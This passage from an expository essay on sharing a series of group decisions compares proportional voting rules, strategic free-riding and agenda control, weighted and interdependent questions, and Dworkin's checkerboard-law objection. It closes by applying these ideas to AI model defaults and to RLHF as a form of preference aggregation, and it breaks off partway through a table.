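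| Rule | Average | 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| PAV | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Equal Shares | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Perpetual Quota | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Perpetual Consensus | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Round robin | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Average satisfaction is about 10% lower under PAV than under approval voting, and 22% lower under Perpetual Consensus. If the two clusters were completely opposed blocs, proportional shares would lower average satisfaction by 17%. PAV's loss is probably smaller than that because the clusters are loose, so some decisions please people in both, and because PAV is given all the ballots in advance.

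With four clusters, average satisfaction was 0.30 under approval voting and 0.27 under PAV, again a loss of about 10%, while the 25th percentile rose from 0.03 to 0.18. The proportional rules ranked in nearly the same order by average satisfaction in every setting. PAV was less dominant when two clusters of 60% and 40% lay close together. In that setting, Perpetual Quota often had a higher 25th percentile than PAV, and Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares did noticeably worse.

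The 25th percentile can miss a small minority. Chandak and colleagues also tested clusters of 80% and 20% of voters. If the smaller cluster loses every time, the 25th-percentile voter still belongs to the larger one, so the figure may look high while a fifth of the voters win nothing.

### Real ballots

In a simulation, the researcher chooses how divided the voters are, so Chandak and colleagues also used anonymized ballots that American counties publish after elections. These records show how each person voted in every contest, from federal offices to local boards and ballot measures. The researchers treated voters who received the same ballot paper as one group deciding everything on it. This gave them 41 voting districts in Shasta County, California, and 169 in 14 Colorado counties, all from the 2022 general elections. Shasta districts averaged 32 contests and 1,682 voters.

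The ballots did not quite fit the model, because voters could usually choose only one candidate but could choose several when a board had several seats. The researchers treated each multi-seat contest as an election for one seat and counted the voter's choices as approvals. They also left out districts with more than 10,000 voters because computing PAV took too long.

Approval voting, which amounts to the rule the counties used, had the highest Gini coefficient and the lowest 25th percentile of all the rules. PAV made satisfaction more equal, and Chandak and colleagues call the difference in average satisfaction between the two rules "almost negligible".

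The averages don't show why the loss was so small. It may be because ballots mix many kinds of contest. Two neighbours who disagree about the governor may agree about a judge or a bond measure, so few voters are on the losing side throughout and PAV has less to correct. PAV can also make its corrections in close contests, where each change loses only a few approvals. Compromise candidates are a less likely reason, because most voters could mark only one name.

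The result may not carry over to other groups. A district does not elect a governor by itself, and voters who are a minority in one district may be a majority in the state. The study also gives a seat on a local board the same weight as a seat in the Senate. Chandak and colleagues say that much more analysis is needed to understand how the rules behave on political ballots.

### Judging the loss

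A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, should accept these losses only if something else makes up for them. For example, a person's first few wins might matter more than later ones. PAV's score counts wins this way, and in the 60–40 example it is about 311 under majority rule and 452 under proportional shares. A utilitarian who values wins as PAV does should therefore use PAV. If every win matters equally, a utilitarian should keep majority rule in the 60–40 example but would have little reason to object to PAV on the Colorado ballots.

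An egalitarian may think proportional shares don't go far enough, since each of the 40 still wins 20 fewer questions than each of the 60. Dividing the questions equally would remove that gap and lower the average only from 52 to 50. But equality alone is a poor guide to how the less satisfied voters fare. In the simulation with two clusters, round robin and PAV had almost the same Gini coefficient, yet the voter at the 25th percentile won 16% of the questions under round robin and 25% under PAV. An egalitarian who cares about the less satisfied voters should prefer PAV to round robin.

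Defenders of majority rule can point out that the loss is largest where blocs are most opposed, which is also where proportional rules change the most decisions. They can add that a small average loss doesn't justify each change. If PAV decided a real election, a candidate with 49% of the vote could take office over one with 51%. Total satisfaction would fall by only two approvals per hundred voters, but the majority would lose the official it had chosen.

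## Insincere ballots and control of the agenda

When preferences are separable, voters have no reason to cast an insincere ballot under question-by-question majority, because it can only help the option they like less and has no effect on any other question. The same is true with more than two options if the option with the most approvals wins and voters care only about how many outcomes they approve.

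Proportional rules favour people who have often lost, but the group can tell who has lost only by looking at the ballots, so a voter can gain influence by pretending to have lost.

### Free-riding

Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, study the simplest way to vote insincerely. A free-rider leaves an option she likes off her ballot because she expects it to win anyway. If it does, she gets what she wants, but the group records a loss for her and gives her more weight in later decisions.

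*Online Temporal Voting* gives an example under Sequential Phragmén. Under this rule, supporters of the winning option share a load of 1, and the option that leaves its supporters with the lowest load wins. In the example, three voters all want *a* on the first question, and each wants a different option on the second.

| | Everyone is honest | Voter 3 marks *b* on question 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of question 1 | *a* | *a* |
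| Loads of voters 1, 2 and 3 afterwards | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Load on question 2 if voter 1's, 2's or 3's option wins | 4/3, 4/3, 4/3 | 3/2, 3/2, 1 |
| Winner of question 2 | A tie, which voter 3 may lose | Voter 3's option |

This disadvantages the other two voters, because their loads after the first question rise from 1/3 to 1/2. If voter 2 also marks *b* for the same reason, then *b* wins, although all three wanted *a*.

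A voter can also lose by misreporting on too many questions. Suppose three voters use Equal Shares for four questions, agree on the first three and all want different options on the fourth. Each voter has a budget of 1, and each decision costs 3/4. If everyone is honest, each voter pays 1/4 for each of the first three decisions, and nobody can afford the fourth alone. If voter 3 marks a false option on questions 2 and 3, the others spend their whole budgets on the first three decisions, and she can buy the fourth. But if she marks a false option on question 1 as well, the others can no longer afford question 3. She then buys the false option there with her own budget, and gets what she wants on two questions instead of four.

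In a group of 100, one voter who free-rides on a unanimous question saves only a hundredth of a load, but a bloc can gain much more. Suppose the blocs of 60 and 40 agree on 30 questions and then disagree on 50. Under Sequential Phragmén with honest ballots, the smaller bloc wins 20 of the 50. If its members leave their ballots blank on the first 30 questions, the larger bloc carries the whole load for them, and the smaller bloc wins 32 of the 50. If the larger bloc also left its ballots blank, nobody would vote for the options that everyone wants.

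### Whether it pays

Lackner and colleagues prove that voters can gain by free-riding under every rule in two large families, except the rule that maximizes total satisfaction. One family scores each voter's wins, as PAV does, and the other weights voters by how satisfied they are compared with everyone else.

A small example shows how a voter can gain by free-riding under both PAV and Perpetual PAV. Four voters agree on one question and split two against two on the next. If everyone votes honestly, the second question is a tie. If one voter withholds approval on the first question, Perpetual PAV gives that voter a weight of 1 on the second and the others 1/2 each, so the free-rider's side wins by 1.5 to 1.

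But free-riding can backfire. The next table shows an example from Lackner and colleagues. The rule always picks the option that does most for the least satisfied voter, and breaks ties in favour of *a*. In the last column, voter 1 falsely marks *b* on question 2.

| Question | Ballots of voters 1 to 5 | Winner if everyone is honest | Winner if voter 1 free-rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, b, b, a, a | *a* | *a* |
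| 2 | a, a, a, a, a | *a* | *a* |
| 3 | b, a, a, b, b | *a* | *b* |
| 4 | b, b, c, a, a | *b* | *a* |
| 5 | b, a, b, b, b | *b* | *a* |

Free-riding makes voter 1 look worse off than everyone else and wins her the third question. But voters 1, 2 and 3 then have one recorded win each, and no option on the last two questions pleases all three. Both questions go to *a* by default, so voter 1 wins two questions instead of three.

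Lackner and colleagues find the same risk under every rule that, like Perpetual PAV, settles questions in order and gives voters less weight the more they have won. Leximin is one exception among the rules they study, because free-riding under it never hurts the free-rider. It uses all the ballots at once to make the least satisfied voter as satisfied as possible, then the next least satisfied, and so on.

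Free-riding is also hard to plan. Under PAV, even finding the outcome is hard, and it is NP-hard to work out whether a voter can withhold approval from a winner without making it lose. When a rule settles questions in order, the outcome is easy to calculate, but working out whether free-riding will benefit the voter is still computationally hard and requires everyone's ballots on the later questions. In simulations, Lackner and colleagues found that free-riders were more likely to gain than lose, but that the risk was significant. They conclude that free-riding is less tempting than it looks.

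This is only partly reassuring. Hardness results concern worst cases, and three friends choosing restaurants can easily work out what will happen. Voters who gain more often than they lose may also accept the risk.

### What no rule can guarantee

A rule that removes the temptation to vote insincerely may have to give up proportionality or weak efficiency. Peters (2021) proved in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* that no rule for approval ballots can be proportional, strategyproof and weakly efficient in committee elections with at least three seats and more candidates than seats, when the number of voters is a multiple of the number of seats.

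Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, extended this to elections in which voters approve parties and a party can win several seats. They require only that a party receive at least *c* of the *k* seats if a fraction *c*/*k* of the voters approve that party and no other. Even so, no strategyproof rule that treats voters equally meets this requirement when there are at least three seats and at least four parties, and the number of voters is a multiple of twice the number of seats. To prove this, they wrote the requirements for three seats, four parties and six voters as a logical formula, used a computer to show that the formula could not be satisfied, and extended the result to larger numbers by induction.

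Chandak and colleagues point out that these elections are a special case of a series of decisions, one in which the options and ballots never change. A rule that is strategyproof for every series must therefore be strategyproof for these elections too. *Online Temporal Voting* treats the conflict between proportionality and strategyproofness in a series as unproven, but the theorem already proves it in some cases, such as when 100 voters decide 10 questions with at least four options each.

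Delemazure and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, that no voter who wins nothing should have a reason to misreport. Most common rules fail even this. Among rules of PAV's type, the only one that meets it and gives minimal representation to large enough groups is the rule that maximizes the number of voters with at least one win. That rule ignores every win after a voter's first, so it is poorly suited to sharing out a long series of decisions.

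### Longer series

The conflict disappears when the number of questions is a multiple of the number of voters, because each voter can then decide an equal number of questions. This is proportional and gives nobody a reason to misreport. Peters's theorem has no such exception, since a committee cannot elect the same candidate twice.

If the last cycle of turns is incomplete, some groups may fall short of their PJR claims. With 100 voters, the shortfall is never more than 25 questions, however long the series. For example, after 1,050 questions, 50 voters who agree on everything have won at least 500 and have a claim to 525. *Online Temporal Voting* proves that after *q* complete cycles a group has won at least *q*/(*q* + 1) of its PJR claim, so in a long series the shortfall becomes negligible relative to the claim.

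Repetition therefore makes manipulation easier under rules that use the record, because free-riding only helps a voter if there is a later question. Under Sequential Phragmén, a false ballot never helps a voter on the current question, since dropping a losing option from a ballot doesn't change the winner and adding an option can only help that option. The same is true of Equal Shares if the group stops when voters' remaining budgets can't cover another decision, so someone about to leave the group has no reason to misreport under either rule. But a long series also makes it possible to combine proportional shares with strategyproofness, as turn-taking does. Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas similarly use repetition to encourage truthful reports.

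Honest voters can also lose guarantees when others cast false ballots. Suppose 100 voters decide 1,000 questions under a rule that satisfies PJR, and 40 of them agree on everything, which gives them a claim to 400 questions as a group. If one of them casts false ballots, the other 39 still have a claim to 390. If all 40 cast false ballots that show no agreement, PJR guarantees each of them only 10 wins, possibly on the same 10 questions. This is a worst case, and *Online Temporal Voting* leaves open whether any rule does this badly.

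### Adding questions that everyone agrees on

The person who sets the agenda can manipulate a rule without casting a false ballot. Under Sequential Phragmén, suppose voters 1 and 2 always want *a*, voter 3 always wants *b*, and ties go to *a*. After two questions the loads are 1, 1 and 0, so voter 3 wins the third. But a chair who sides with the majority can first add a question on which everyone agrees. The rule evens out the loads as far as possible, so voter 3 takes the whole load of that decision. The loads are then 1, 1 and 1, and *a* wins the next contested question. By adding a unanimous question after every two contested ones, the chair can keep voter 3 from ever winning a contested question.

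The outcome still satisfies PJR, because voter 3 approves the result of every third question. PAV has the same weakness. If blocs of 60 and 40 disagree on 20 questions, PAV gives the smaller bloc eight of them. If the agenda also includes 80 questions on which everyone agrees, the smaller bloc wins none of the 20.

To prevent this, *Perpetual Voting* proposes the condition that adding an uncontroversial question anywhere in the series must not change the outcome of any other question. A question is uncontroversial if there is exactly one option that everyone approves. According to the paper, approval voting and four of the rules that use past results meet the condition, and three do not.

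| Rule | Effect of a unanimous question | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual Quota | Everyone's target and wins rise by 1, so weights stay the same | Yes |
| Perpetual Unit-Cost, which adds 1 to a voter's weight after each loss | Nobody loses, so weights stay the same | Yes |
| Perpetual Equality | Everyone gains one win, so relative weights stay the same | Yes |
| Perpetual Consensus | Weights stay the same if all are positive | Yes |
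| Perpetual PAV | Weights of 1 and 1/2 become 1/2 and 1/3 | No |
| Perpetual Nash, which maximizes the product of voters' wins | Differences in past wins matter less | No |
| Perpetual Reset | All weights return to 1 | No |

Perpetual Reset is especially easy to exploit. If one member of a group of five always disagrees with the other four, her weight rises by 1 after each loss until she can outvote them. Whoever sets the agenda can prevent this by adding a unanimous question after every third contested one, which resets her weight. The rule's limit on dry spells does not protect her, because the unanimous questions count as wins.

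The condition applies only when everyone agrees. If a group tried to protect itself by leaving unanimous questions out of the record, it would also give people a new reason to vote insincerely, since a single dissenting ballot would put a question back in the record.

### Reordering and splitting questions

A chair who knows the record can also predict which bloc will win next. Under Sequential Phragmén, if ties go to the larger bloc, the blocs of 60 and 40 win the first five contested questions in the order larger, smaller, larger, larger, smaller. A chair from the larger bloc can put the two least important questions second and fifth, so that the smaller bloc wins exactly its proportional share of the questions but loses the three most important.

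The smaller bloc's members can protect themselves by leaving their ballots blank on the second question. The larger bloc then takes the load for that question, so the smaller bloc wins the third. This is the same tactic as free-riding on a unanimous question, but here it defends a minority against the chair's control of the agenda. It works only if the minority's members know which questions are coming. The order of questions does not affect PAV, because PAV uses all ballots at once.

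Splitting a question works in a similar way. If the smaller bloc is about to win a vote on the date of a festival, the chair can hold separate votes on the day and the starting time. The smaller bloc may win both, but it will have used two of its wins on one minor matter.

### Storable votes with a chair

The same trick seems possible with storable votes. A chair could put the questions other members care about most first, wait for them to use their bonus votes, and then win on the question he cares about most. Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, studied a committee in which each member has one bonus vote and knows all the proposals and how much each matters to them. The chair chooses only the order of the proposals.

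In one equilibrium, the chair orders the proposals at random and everyone casts the bonus vote on the proposal they care about most, just as they would without a chair. In other equilibria, the order reveals something about the chair's priorities. Suppose three members vote on two proposals, and everyone expects the chair to put the proposal he cares about most first and cast his bonus vote on it. Each of the other two members then does best to cast a bonus vote on the first proposal only if it matters to them at least one and a half times as much as the second. They do so a third of the time instead of half, so the chair is more likely to win the first vote.

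The chair benefits because the others can predict his vote, but his advantage is small. With three members and three proposals, his expected payoff is at most about 2% higher than the others'. In Casella's calculations with evenly distributed preference strengths, his control of the agenda changed total welfare by at most about 0.2%.

Casella tested this with 112 students at New York University, who voted on three proposals in groups of three or four. A computer chose the order in some rounds, and a student acting as chair chose it in others. When the computer chose, students failed to cast their bonus vote on the theoretically recommended proposal in 8% of rounds. When the chair chose, the figure was 10% assuming that the order revealed nothing, and 15% assuming that it fully revealed the chair's favourite. Most students apparently ignored the order and cast their bonus vote on the proposal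 that mattered most to them, and their earnings were almost exactly as predicted.

This is good evidence that a chair gains little from reordering a short, known list, but Casella did not test splitting or adding questions, and splitting could matter more. In the earlier example with 55 and 45 citizens, the minority won question 3 by adding its 45 bonus votes to its regular votes. If the chair split that question into ten parts without giving out more bonus votes, the minority would need 11 bonus votes to win each part by 56 to 55, so it could win only four parts. Adding unanimous questions does less harm, because nobody needs to spend a bonus vote on them.

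### The four approaches compared

The table assumes separable preferences and uses Sequential Phragmén to represent proportional rules. Taking turns in a fixed order has its own row because its weaknesses are so different.

| Approach | Can a false ballot help? | Does the order matter? | Do added unanimous questions matter? | Does splitting matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | No | No | No | No |
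| Sequential Phragmén | Yes, on later questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Storable votes | No, but voters must choose where to spend votes | Slightly | Hardly | Yes, if the number of votes is fixed |
| Random ballot | No | No | No | Yes, it adds draws |
| Taking turns | No | Yes | Yes, they use up turns | Yes |

Majority rule is the safest against every kind of manipulation, but only because it doesn't use the record of past decisions. Random ballot doesn't use the record either, and the only manipulation that matters under it is splitting a question into parts. Splitting doesn't change either side's expected share of the decisions, but it does change the risk. A bloc of 40 voters out of 100 has a 40% chance of winning a single question. If the question is split into three parts, the bloc has a 78% chance of winning at least one, and the other 60 voters have only a 22% chance of winning all three.

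The chair has the most power when members take turns deciding, since he can save questions on which everyone agrees for his opponents' turns. Drawing the decider's name only after each question is fixed limits this power.

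## Questions that differ in weight or depend on each other

Proportional rules guarantee groups a share of the number of decisions, which can mean little if some decisions matter much more than others. Suppose the blocs of 60 and 40 disagree on 100 questions, and everyone agrees that 60 questions are important and 40 are trivial. If the larger bloc wins the 60 important questions and the smaller bloc wins the 40 trivial ones, the package satisfies both PJR and EJR. But if important questions are worth 10 points each and trivial ones 1 point each, the smaller bloc gets only 40 of the 640 points, or about 6%.

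A chair can cause this by reordering or splitting questions, but it can also happen by accident. Under Equal Shares, the larger bloc wins the first 60 questions, so it wins all the important ones if the group settles those first.

### Sharing out weight instead of wins

One remedy is to give the smaller bloc 40% of the points, or 256, instead of 40% of the questions. *Apportionment with Weighted Seats* (Chingoma, Endriss and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for parties that divide up offices of unequal value. Its main example is the German Bundestag, where parties usually negotiate over who chairs each committee. In 8 of 20 terms since 1949 they could not agree and used a standard formula, which counts the chair of the tourism committee as much as the chair of the budget committee. The same model fits a series of questions on which fixed blocs always disagree, with questions in place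 of offices.

One of their methods adapts the D'Hondt formula, which many countries use to allocate parliamentary seats. It assigns the offices in order of value, starting with the most valuable. Each office goes to the party with the highest value of

votes / (value of the offices the party already has + value of this office).

The table applies the method to their example of three parties with 60, 30 and 10 votes.

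| Value of the office | Party with 60 votes | Party with 30 votes | Party with 10 votes | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Party with 60 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 5 | 1.67 | Party with 30 |
| 4 | 4.29 | 3 | 2.5 | Party with 60 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 5 | Party with 10 |

The parties end up with 14, 6 and 2 points, close to their exact shares of 13.2, 6.6 and 2.2. In the example with 100 questions, the method gives the smaller bloc 24 important questions and 16 trivial ones, which are worth exactly 256 points.

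The result depends on the order in which questions are assigned. Suppose two equal blocs face one question worth 10 points and ten questions worth 1 point each. If the method starts with the big question, one bloc wins it, the other wins the ten small ones, and each has 10 points. If the small questions come first, each bloc wins five, and whichever then wins the big question leads by 15 points to 5. A group that decides questions as they arise can't choose their order, so it cannot rely on this method.

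Exact shares may be impossible even when all questions are known in advance. If two equal parties divide offices worth 99 and 1 points, each has a claim to 50 points, but one of them will get at most 1. The weighted D'Hondt method offers a weaker guarantee. If a party ends up below its share, its shortfall is smaller than the value of any single office held by a party above its share.

A still weaker guarantee requires only that gaining some office, however valuable, would lift the party past its share. Suppose two parties have 10 votes and 2 votes, and three offices are worth 10, 1 and 1. The ordinary D'Hondt formula gives all three to the larger party. This meets the weaker guarantee, because the office worth 10 would lift the smaller party past its share of 2. The weighted method gives the smaller party both minor offices, which together are worth exactly its share.

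### Who sets the weights

The stronger guarantee depends on everyone using the same weights. Sometimes monetary value can serve as the weight, as when creditors divide a bankrupt person's house and furniture. A town could likewise weight building projects by their cost. But cost is a poor guide to the importance of closing a road to cars or renaming a square.

If a majority sets the weights after the votes, it can use up most of the minority's claim by declaring that one question the minority won counts as much as twenty others. Setting the weights beforehand prevents this, but only for questions the group can foresee. Each bloc could instead state its own weights, but Chingoma and colleagues point out that this requires a lot of information from the parties and weakens the known guarantees. It also gives blocs a reason to exaggerate, which storable votes limit by giving everyone the same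 budget.

*Electing the Executive Branch* (Page, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020) proposes that citizens elect government ministers directly, which raises the same problem. To keep a majority from filling every office, it uses a rule that weights voters as Perpetual PAV does.

Four computer science students tested the rule in a survey of 500 Israelis, who chose among four candidates for each of 12 ministries. Lashover, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Election of Government Ministers*, report that 43% of respondents were dissatisfied with the resulting government and 33% were satisfied. Many of the dissatisfied said they objected to only one or two ministers. The students see this as a normal result of proportional representation. But it may also mean that some ministries matter more than others, and that one unacceptable minister can outweigh several acceptable ones.

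The survey is weak evidence for either view. The students chose the candidates themselves, told respondents that the result was fair before asking for their opinion, and did not report how many people gave this explanation.

### When one answer depends on another

Weights do not help when the value of one decision depends on another. Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou's *A Problem with Referendums* (2000) studies referendums in which voters must answer linked questions separately. In an example of the kind they discuss, three voters decide whether their town should build a library, a pool and a park. Each thinks the town can afford two projects and that building all three would ruin it.

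| | Library | Pool | Park | Ranks last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | no | all three |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | yes | all three |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | yes | all three |
| Outcome | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | |

These are the ballots from the paradox of multiple elections, but now the outcome is every voter's least favorite, and all three would rather build nothing. As with the three taxpayers, counting wins doesn't reveal the problem, because no other package gives the voters more wins in total. This one even satisfies EJR.

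The voters can avoid this result by deciding the questions in turn. Once the library and the pool have passed, all three vote against the park. But the order then determines who benefits, since voter 1 gets a first choice only because the park came last.

Separate votes can also break a rule that every voter respects. In Grandi's example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach. A majority therefore accepts each point, yet a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

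Grandi proves that if every voter's ballot obeys a rule, the question-by-question majority result will too, provided the rule can be written as a list of conditions that each involve at most two questions. For example, a town may require that it build a bridge only if it also builds the road to it. If a majority wants the bridge and a majority opposes the road, the two majorities must share at least one voter, whose ballot breaks the rule. Three majorities need not have a voter in common, so the result can break a rule such as "build at most two of the three projects" even when every ballot obeys it.

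Proportional rules and lotteries lack even this protection. If 60 people want both the road and the bridge and 40 want neither, giving each bloc one win or drawing a separate ballot for each question may produce the bridge without the road.

### Proportional shares with linked questions

A group can rule out such packages in advance, but then it may be unable to give everyone a fair share. In their work on constrained decisions, Chingoma and colleagues give an example with two voters and two yes/no questions, exactly one of which must pass. The two questions amount to a single decision, so if each voter wants a different one to pass, one voter wins both questions and the other wins neither.

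They therefore let a group complain about a package only if its members agree on some decisions that went against them, and switching those decisions would produce another permitted package. Even so, JR can be impossible to satisfy. In one of their examples, four voters decide eight questions, but the first two must have the same answer as each other, and so must the other six. Each voter wants a different one of the four permitted packages. Whichever package wins, the voter who wanted the opposite answer to every question gets their way on none, despite having a claim to two.

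However, the group can always satisfy EJR in this limited sense when there are at most three yes/no questions and none of them has a fixed answer.

It is also better when the links are simple, such as "the bridge requires the road". The difficulty of a set of links can be measured by *k*, the largest number of decisions that must change together when one of them changes. Suppose 40 of 100 voters agree on 100 questions, and so have a claim to 40 of them. The table shows how many questions at least one of these voters is sure to win under three adapted voting rules, as long as the group can propose a permitted change to no more than 40 decisions.

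| Rule | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Shares, for yes/no questions | 19 | 7 |
| PAV, improving a package step by step | 26 | 10 |
| An auction in which groups pay to change decisions | 39 | 36 |

In the auction, a group can overturn a decision by outbidding the people who last paid for it, and those people get their money back. The auction has by far the strongest guarantee, but it has to compare prices for every possible set of questions. The version of PAV is reasonably quick to calculate when *k* is small. Unlike the guarantee for Equal Shares, the guarantees for the auction and PAV require that no voter's own ballot breaks the rules.

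Voters may also see links between questions that the group has not linked. *Proportionality Guarantees in Elections with Interdependent Issues* (Brill, Markakis and colleagues, 2023) lets voters express these links on conditional ballots. In its example, a town chooses sites for a park, a pedestrian area and a community centre. One voter worries about traffic and approves a site for the community centre only if the pedestrian area is there too. Another approves only plans that put the three projects in different places.

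Under one standard of proportionality, a group's claim is the number of questions on which every member could be satisfied in some way, multiplied by the group's share of the voters. At least one member must win more than this claim minus one. The members need not agree with one another.

No rule can always meet this standard. Suppose four voters decide eight yes/no questions that come in four linked pairs. Each pair has four possible combinations of answers, and each voter accepts a different one and is dissatisfied with both answers under any other. However a pair is decided, one voter wins both questions and the others win neither. The four voters together have a claim to all eight questions, so one of them must win more than seven, that is, all eight. The other three then win nothing, although each has a claim to two questions and must win more than one.

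A rule that treated these voters alike could guarantee groups only about a quarter of their claims over a long series of questions, while rules for independent yes/no questions can guarantee half. With three options per question, and each question linked to two others, the fraction falls to 1/27. Brill and colleagues prove that versions of PAV and Equal Shares still give proportional guarantees, but under different restrictions on the ballots, so neither is better in every case. The conditional version of Equal Shares is hard to compute in general.

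### Changing what is on the ballot

A group can change the questions it votes on instead of changing the voting rule. In 1974, the United States Congress stopped voting on spending requests one at a time and began voting first on total spending and then on how to divide it. In *Voting on multiple issues*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019) study when such changes make voters better off under simple majority rule.

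In the model, each voter has an ideal level of spending on each of two items, and the voter's loss is the squared distance between that ideal point and the outcome. A majority vote on spending for an item selects the median of the voters' ideal levels, but the mean would give the lowest total loss. The group cannot simply use the mean of the levels voters report, because voters would exaggerate to pull it towards their own ideals.

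Suppose one council member wants to spend 10 on schools and nothing on roads, another wants the reverse, and a third wants to spend nothing on either.

| Method | Schools | Roads | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate majority votes | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Vote on the total, then on the division | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| Mean of the ideal points | 3.3 | 3.3 | 133 |

When three members vote separately on schools and roads, two oppose any spending on schools and two oppose any spending on roads, so neither is funded. When they vote instead on the total and its division, two of the three want a total of 10, and the median view on the division is an equal split. The two who want 10 are both better off, but the third would have preferred the separate votes.

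Voting on the total first can also make things worse. Suppose the three members want to spend 5 on schools and 5 on roads, 10 and 10, and 10 and 0. Separate votes give 10 and 5, with a total loss of 75. Voting on the total first gives 5 and 5, with a total loss of 100.

Gershkov and colleagues study electorates so large that only the distribution of opinion matters. If voters' ideal levels for the two items are independent, then under weak conditions voting on some pair of mixtures of the items is better than voting on the items themselves. For example, the mixtures could be the budgets of two agencies that each do some work on both items, rather than the total and the difference.

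Majority voting on any pair of issues produces at most twice the lowest possible loss. If the ideal levels for both items also follow the same distribution, from a broad class that includes the normal distribution, voting on the total and the difference produces a loss within about 14% of the lowest possible.

A persistent minority does not share in these gains. If 60 of 100 voters have the same ideal budget, that budget is the median however the group combines the items.

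### Checkerboard laws

Some questions may be unsuitable for sharing even when the group weights them correctly and dependencies between them cause no problems. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks why a society divided over abortion should not ban it for women born in even years and allow it for women born in odd years. Each side would then get its way in about half the cases. He calls such compromises checkerboard laws and thinks most people would reject them.

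Dworkin argues that neither fairness nor justice easily explains this reaction. If fairness means that each body of opinion should influence the results, a checkerboard law seems fairer than one that gives the majority everything. Justice doesn't always count against such a law either, because someone who thinks a ban is unjust should prefer a law that spares half the women to one that spares none, just as it is better to rescue some prisoners than none, even if luck decides which.

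Dworkin concludes that people also value what he calls integrity, which requires a state to act on a single, coherent set of principles towards everyone. A checkerboard law violates it because the state cannot defend its treatment of one woman by a principle it also applies to the next. The parties may compromise over which principles to adopt, but the resulting law must not apply opposing principles to similar cases.

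This is a serious objection to proportional shares, turn-taking and lotteries, which could all produce such laws. Suppose a town decides 30 applications to build above the usual height, and its two blocs disagree about whether owners have a right to do so. If the blocs of 60 and 40 share these decisions in proportion to their size, 18 owners get one answer and 12 get the other, although their cases are the same.

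Defenders of sharing can reply that most series of decisions are not like this. A town that gives one bloc the library and the other the swimming pool treats nobody inconsistently, because no principle requires the two decisions to match. Dworkin himself accepts arbitrary distinctions on matters of policy, such as allowing shops in one district but not in another.

They can also point to federalism, which allows two regions to treat the same conduct differently. Dworkin's supporters can answer that each region still applies its own principles consistently. But someone who lives just across the border is still treated differently for the same conduct, so the objection to different treatment cannot be absolute.

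A persistent minority can also reply that a consistent set of principles may always be the majority's. Integrity requires the state to apply the same laws to the 40 as to everyone else, but it does not justify never giving the 40 a say in making those laws. This is a good reason to give them influence over the choice of principles. It is a weaker reason to apply different principles to similar people, since the owner who is refused permission may not belong to either bloc.

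Choosing a law by lottery avoids part of the difficulty. If the town draws one ballot to choose a rule for all 30 applications, every owner gets the same answer. But if it draws a new rule every month, it again treats similar owners differently. Ordinary laws change too, but usually because legislators or voters have changed their minds, and the town could not give that reason for a change made by a new draw.

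The objection therefore leaves room for sharing where the group could decide two questions differently without wronging anyone, such as which projects to build, where to hold meetings, which films to show and which research fields a department should hire in. It weighs heavily against sharing decisions about criminal punishment, eligibility for benefits or basic rights. When hiring, a department can let its factions take turns choosing the field, but it should not judge applicants for the same post by different standards.

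Whether a minority may sometimes decide a question does not depend on how much is at stake. A town may let a minority choose the site of a hospital, which is a major decision, but two drivers who commit the same parking offence should pay the same fine, even though parking fines are a minor matter.

A group can still include matters of principle in a proportional scheme by treating all the cases under one principle as a single question with a large weight. Suppose the town settles the 30 building applications with one rule that counts for 30 points, and has 70 other questions worth one point each. Under the weighted D'Hondt method, the bloc of 60 chooses the rule and wins 30 of the other questions, while the bloc of 40 wins the remaining 40. Every owner then gets the same answer, and each bloc gets points in proportion to its size.

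This works only if the minority accepts the exchange. People who want a library more than a swimming pool may gladly give up the pool to get the library, but those who think a law is unjust may not agree that winning on other questions, however many, makes up for it.

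## AI systems that decide many cases for many people

A town that settles 30 building applications with one rule makes only one decision. Many choices about how an AI system behaves are also single decisions that cover many cases. For example, developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, have to choose how a model answers when the user gives no instructions about style, and this default applies in every such conversation.

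*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. If the model answers directly by default, people who want caveats lose in every one of a million conversations. They look like a persistent minority, but the developer has decided only one question, so there is no other decision they could win. If the developer treated tone, length and humour as separate questions, people who lose on one default could win on another.

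A default also differs from a town's decision in whom it affects. A town that closes a road closes it for everyone, but a conversation usually matters mainly to one user, and the next user could get a different kind of answer. The people affected by the result are also often different from those who supplied the preferences. Gârbacea points out that developers collect judgements from a few thousand people and release the model to billions.

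### How training combines preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, human annotators compare pairs of responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which scores responses to predict these choices, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this imitates the Borda voting rule. With enough data and a flexible reward model, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

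Many developers first replace the annotators' individual choices with the majority's choice. The scores then follow Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in one-to-one majority votes. This can change the result, as in this example with three responses.

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | direct | one caveat | many caveats |
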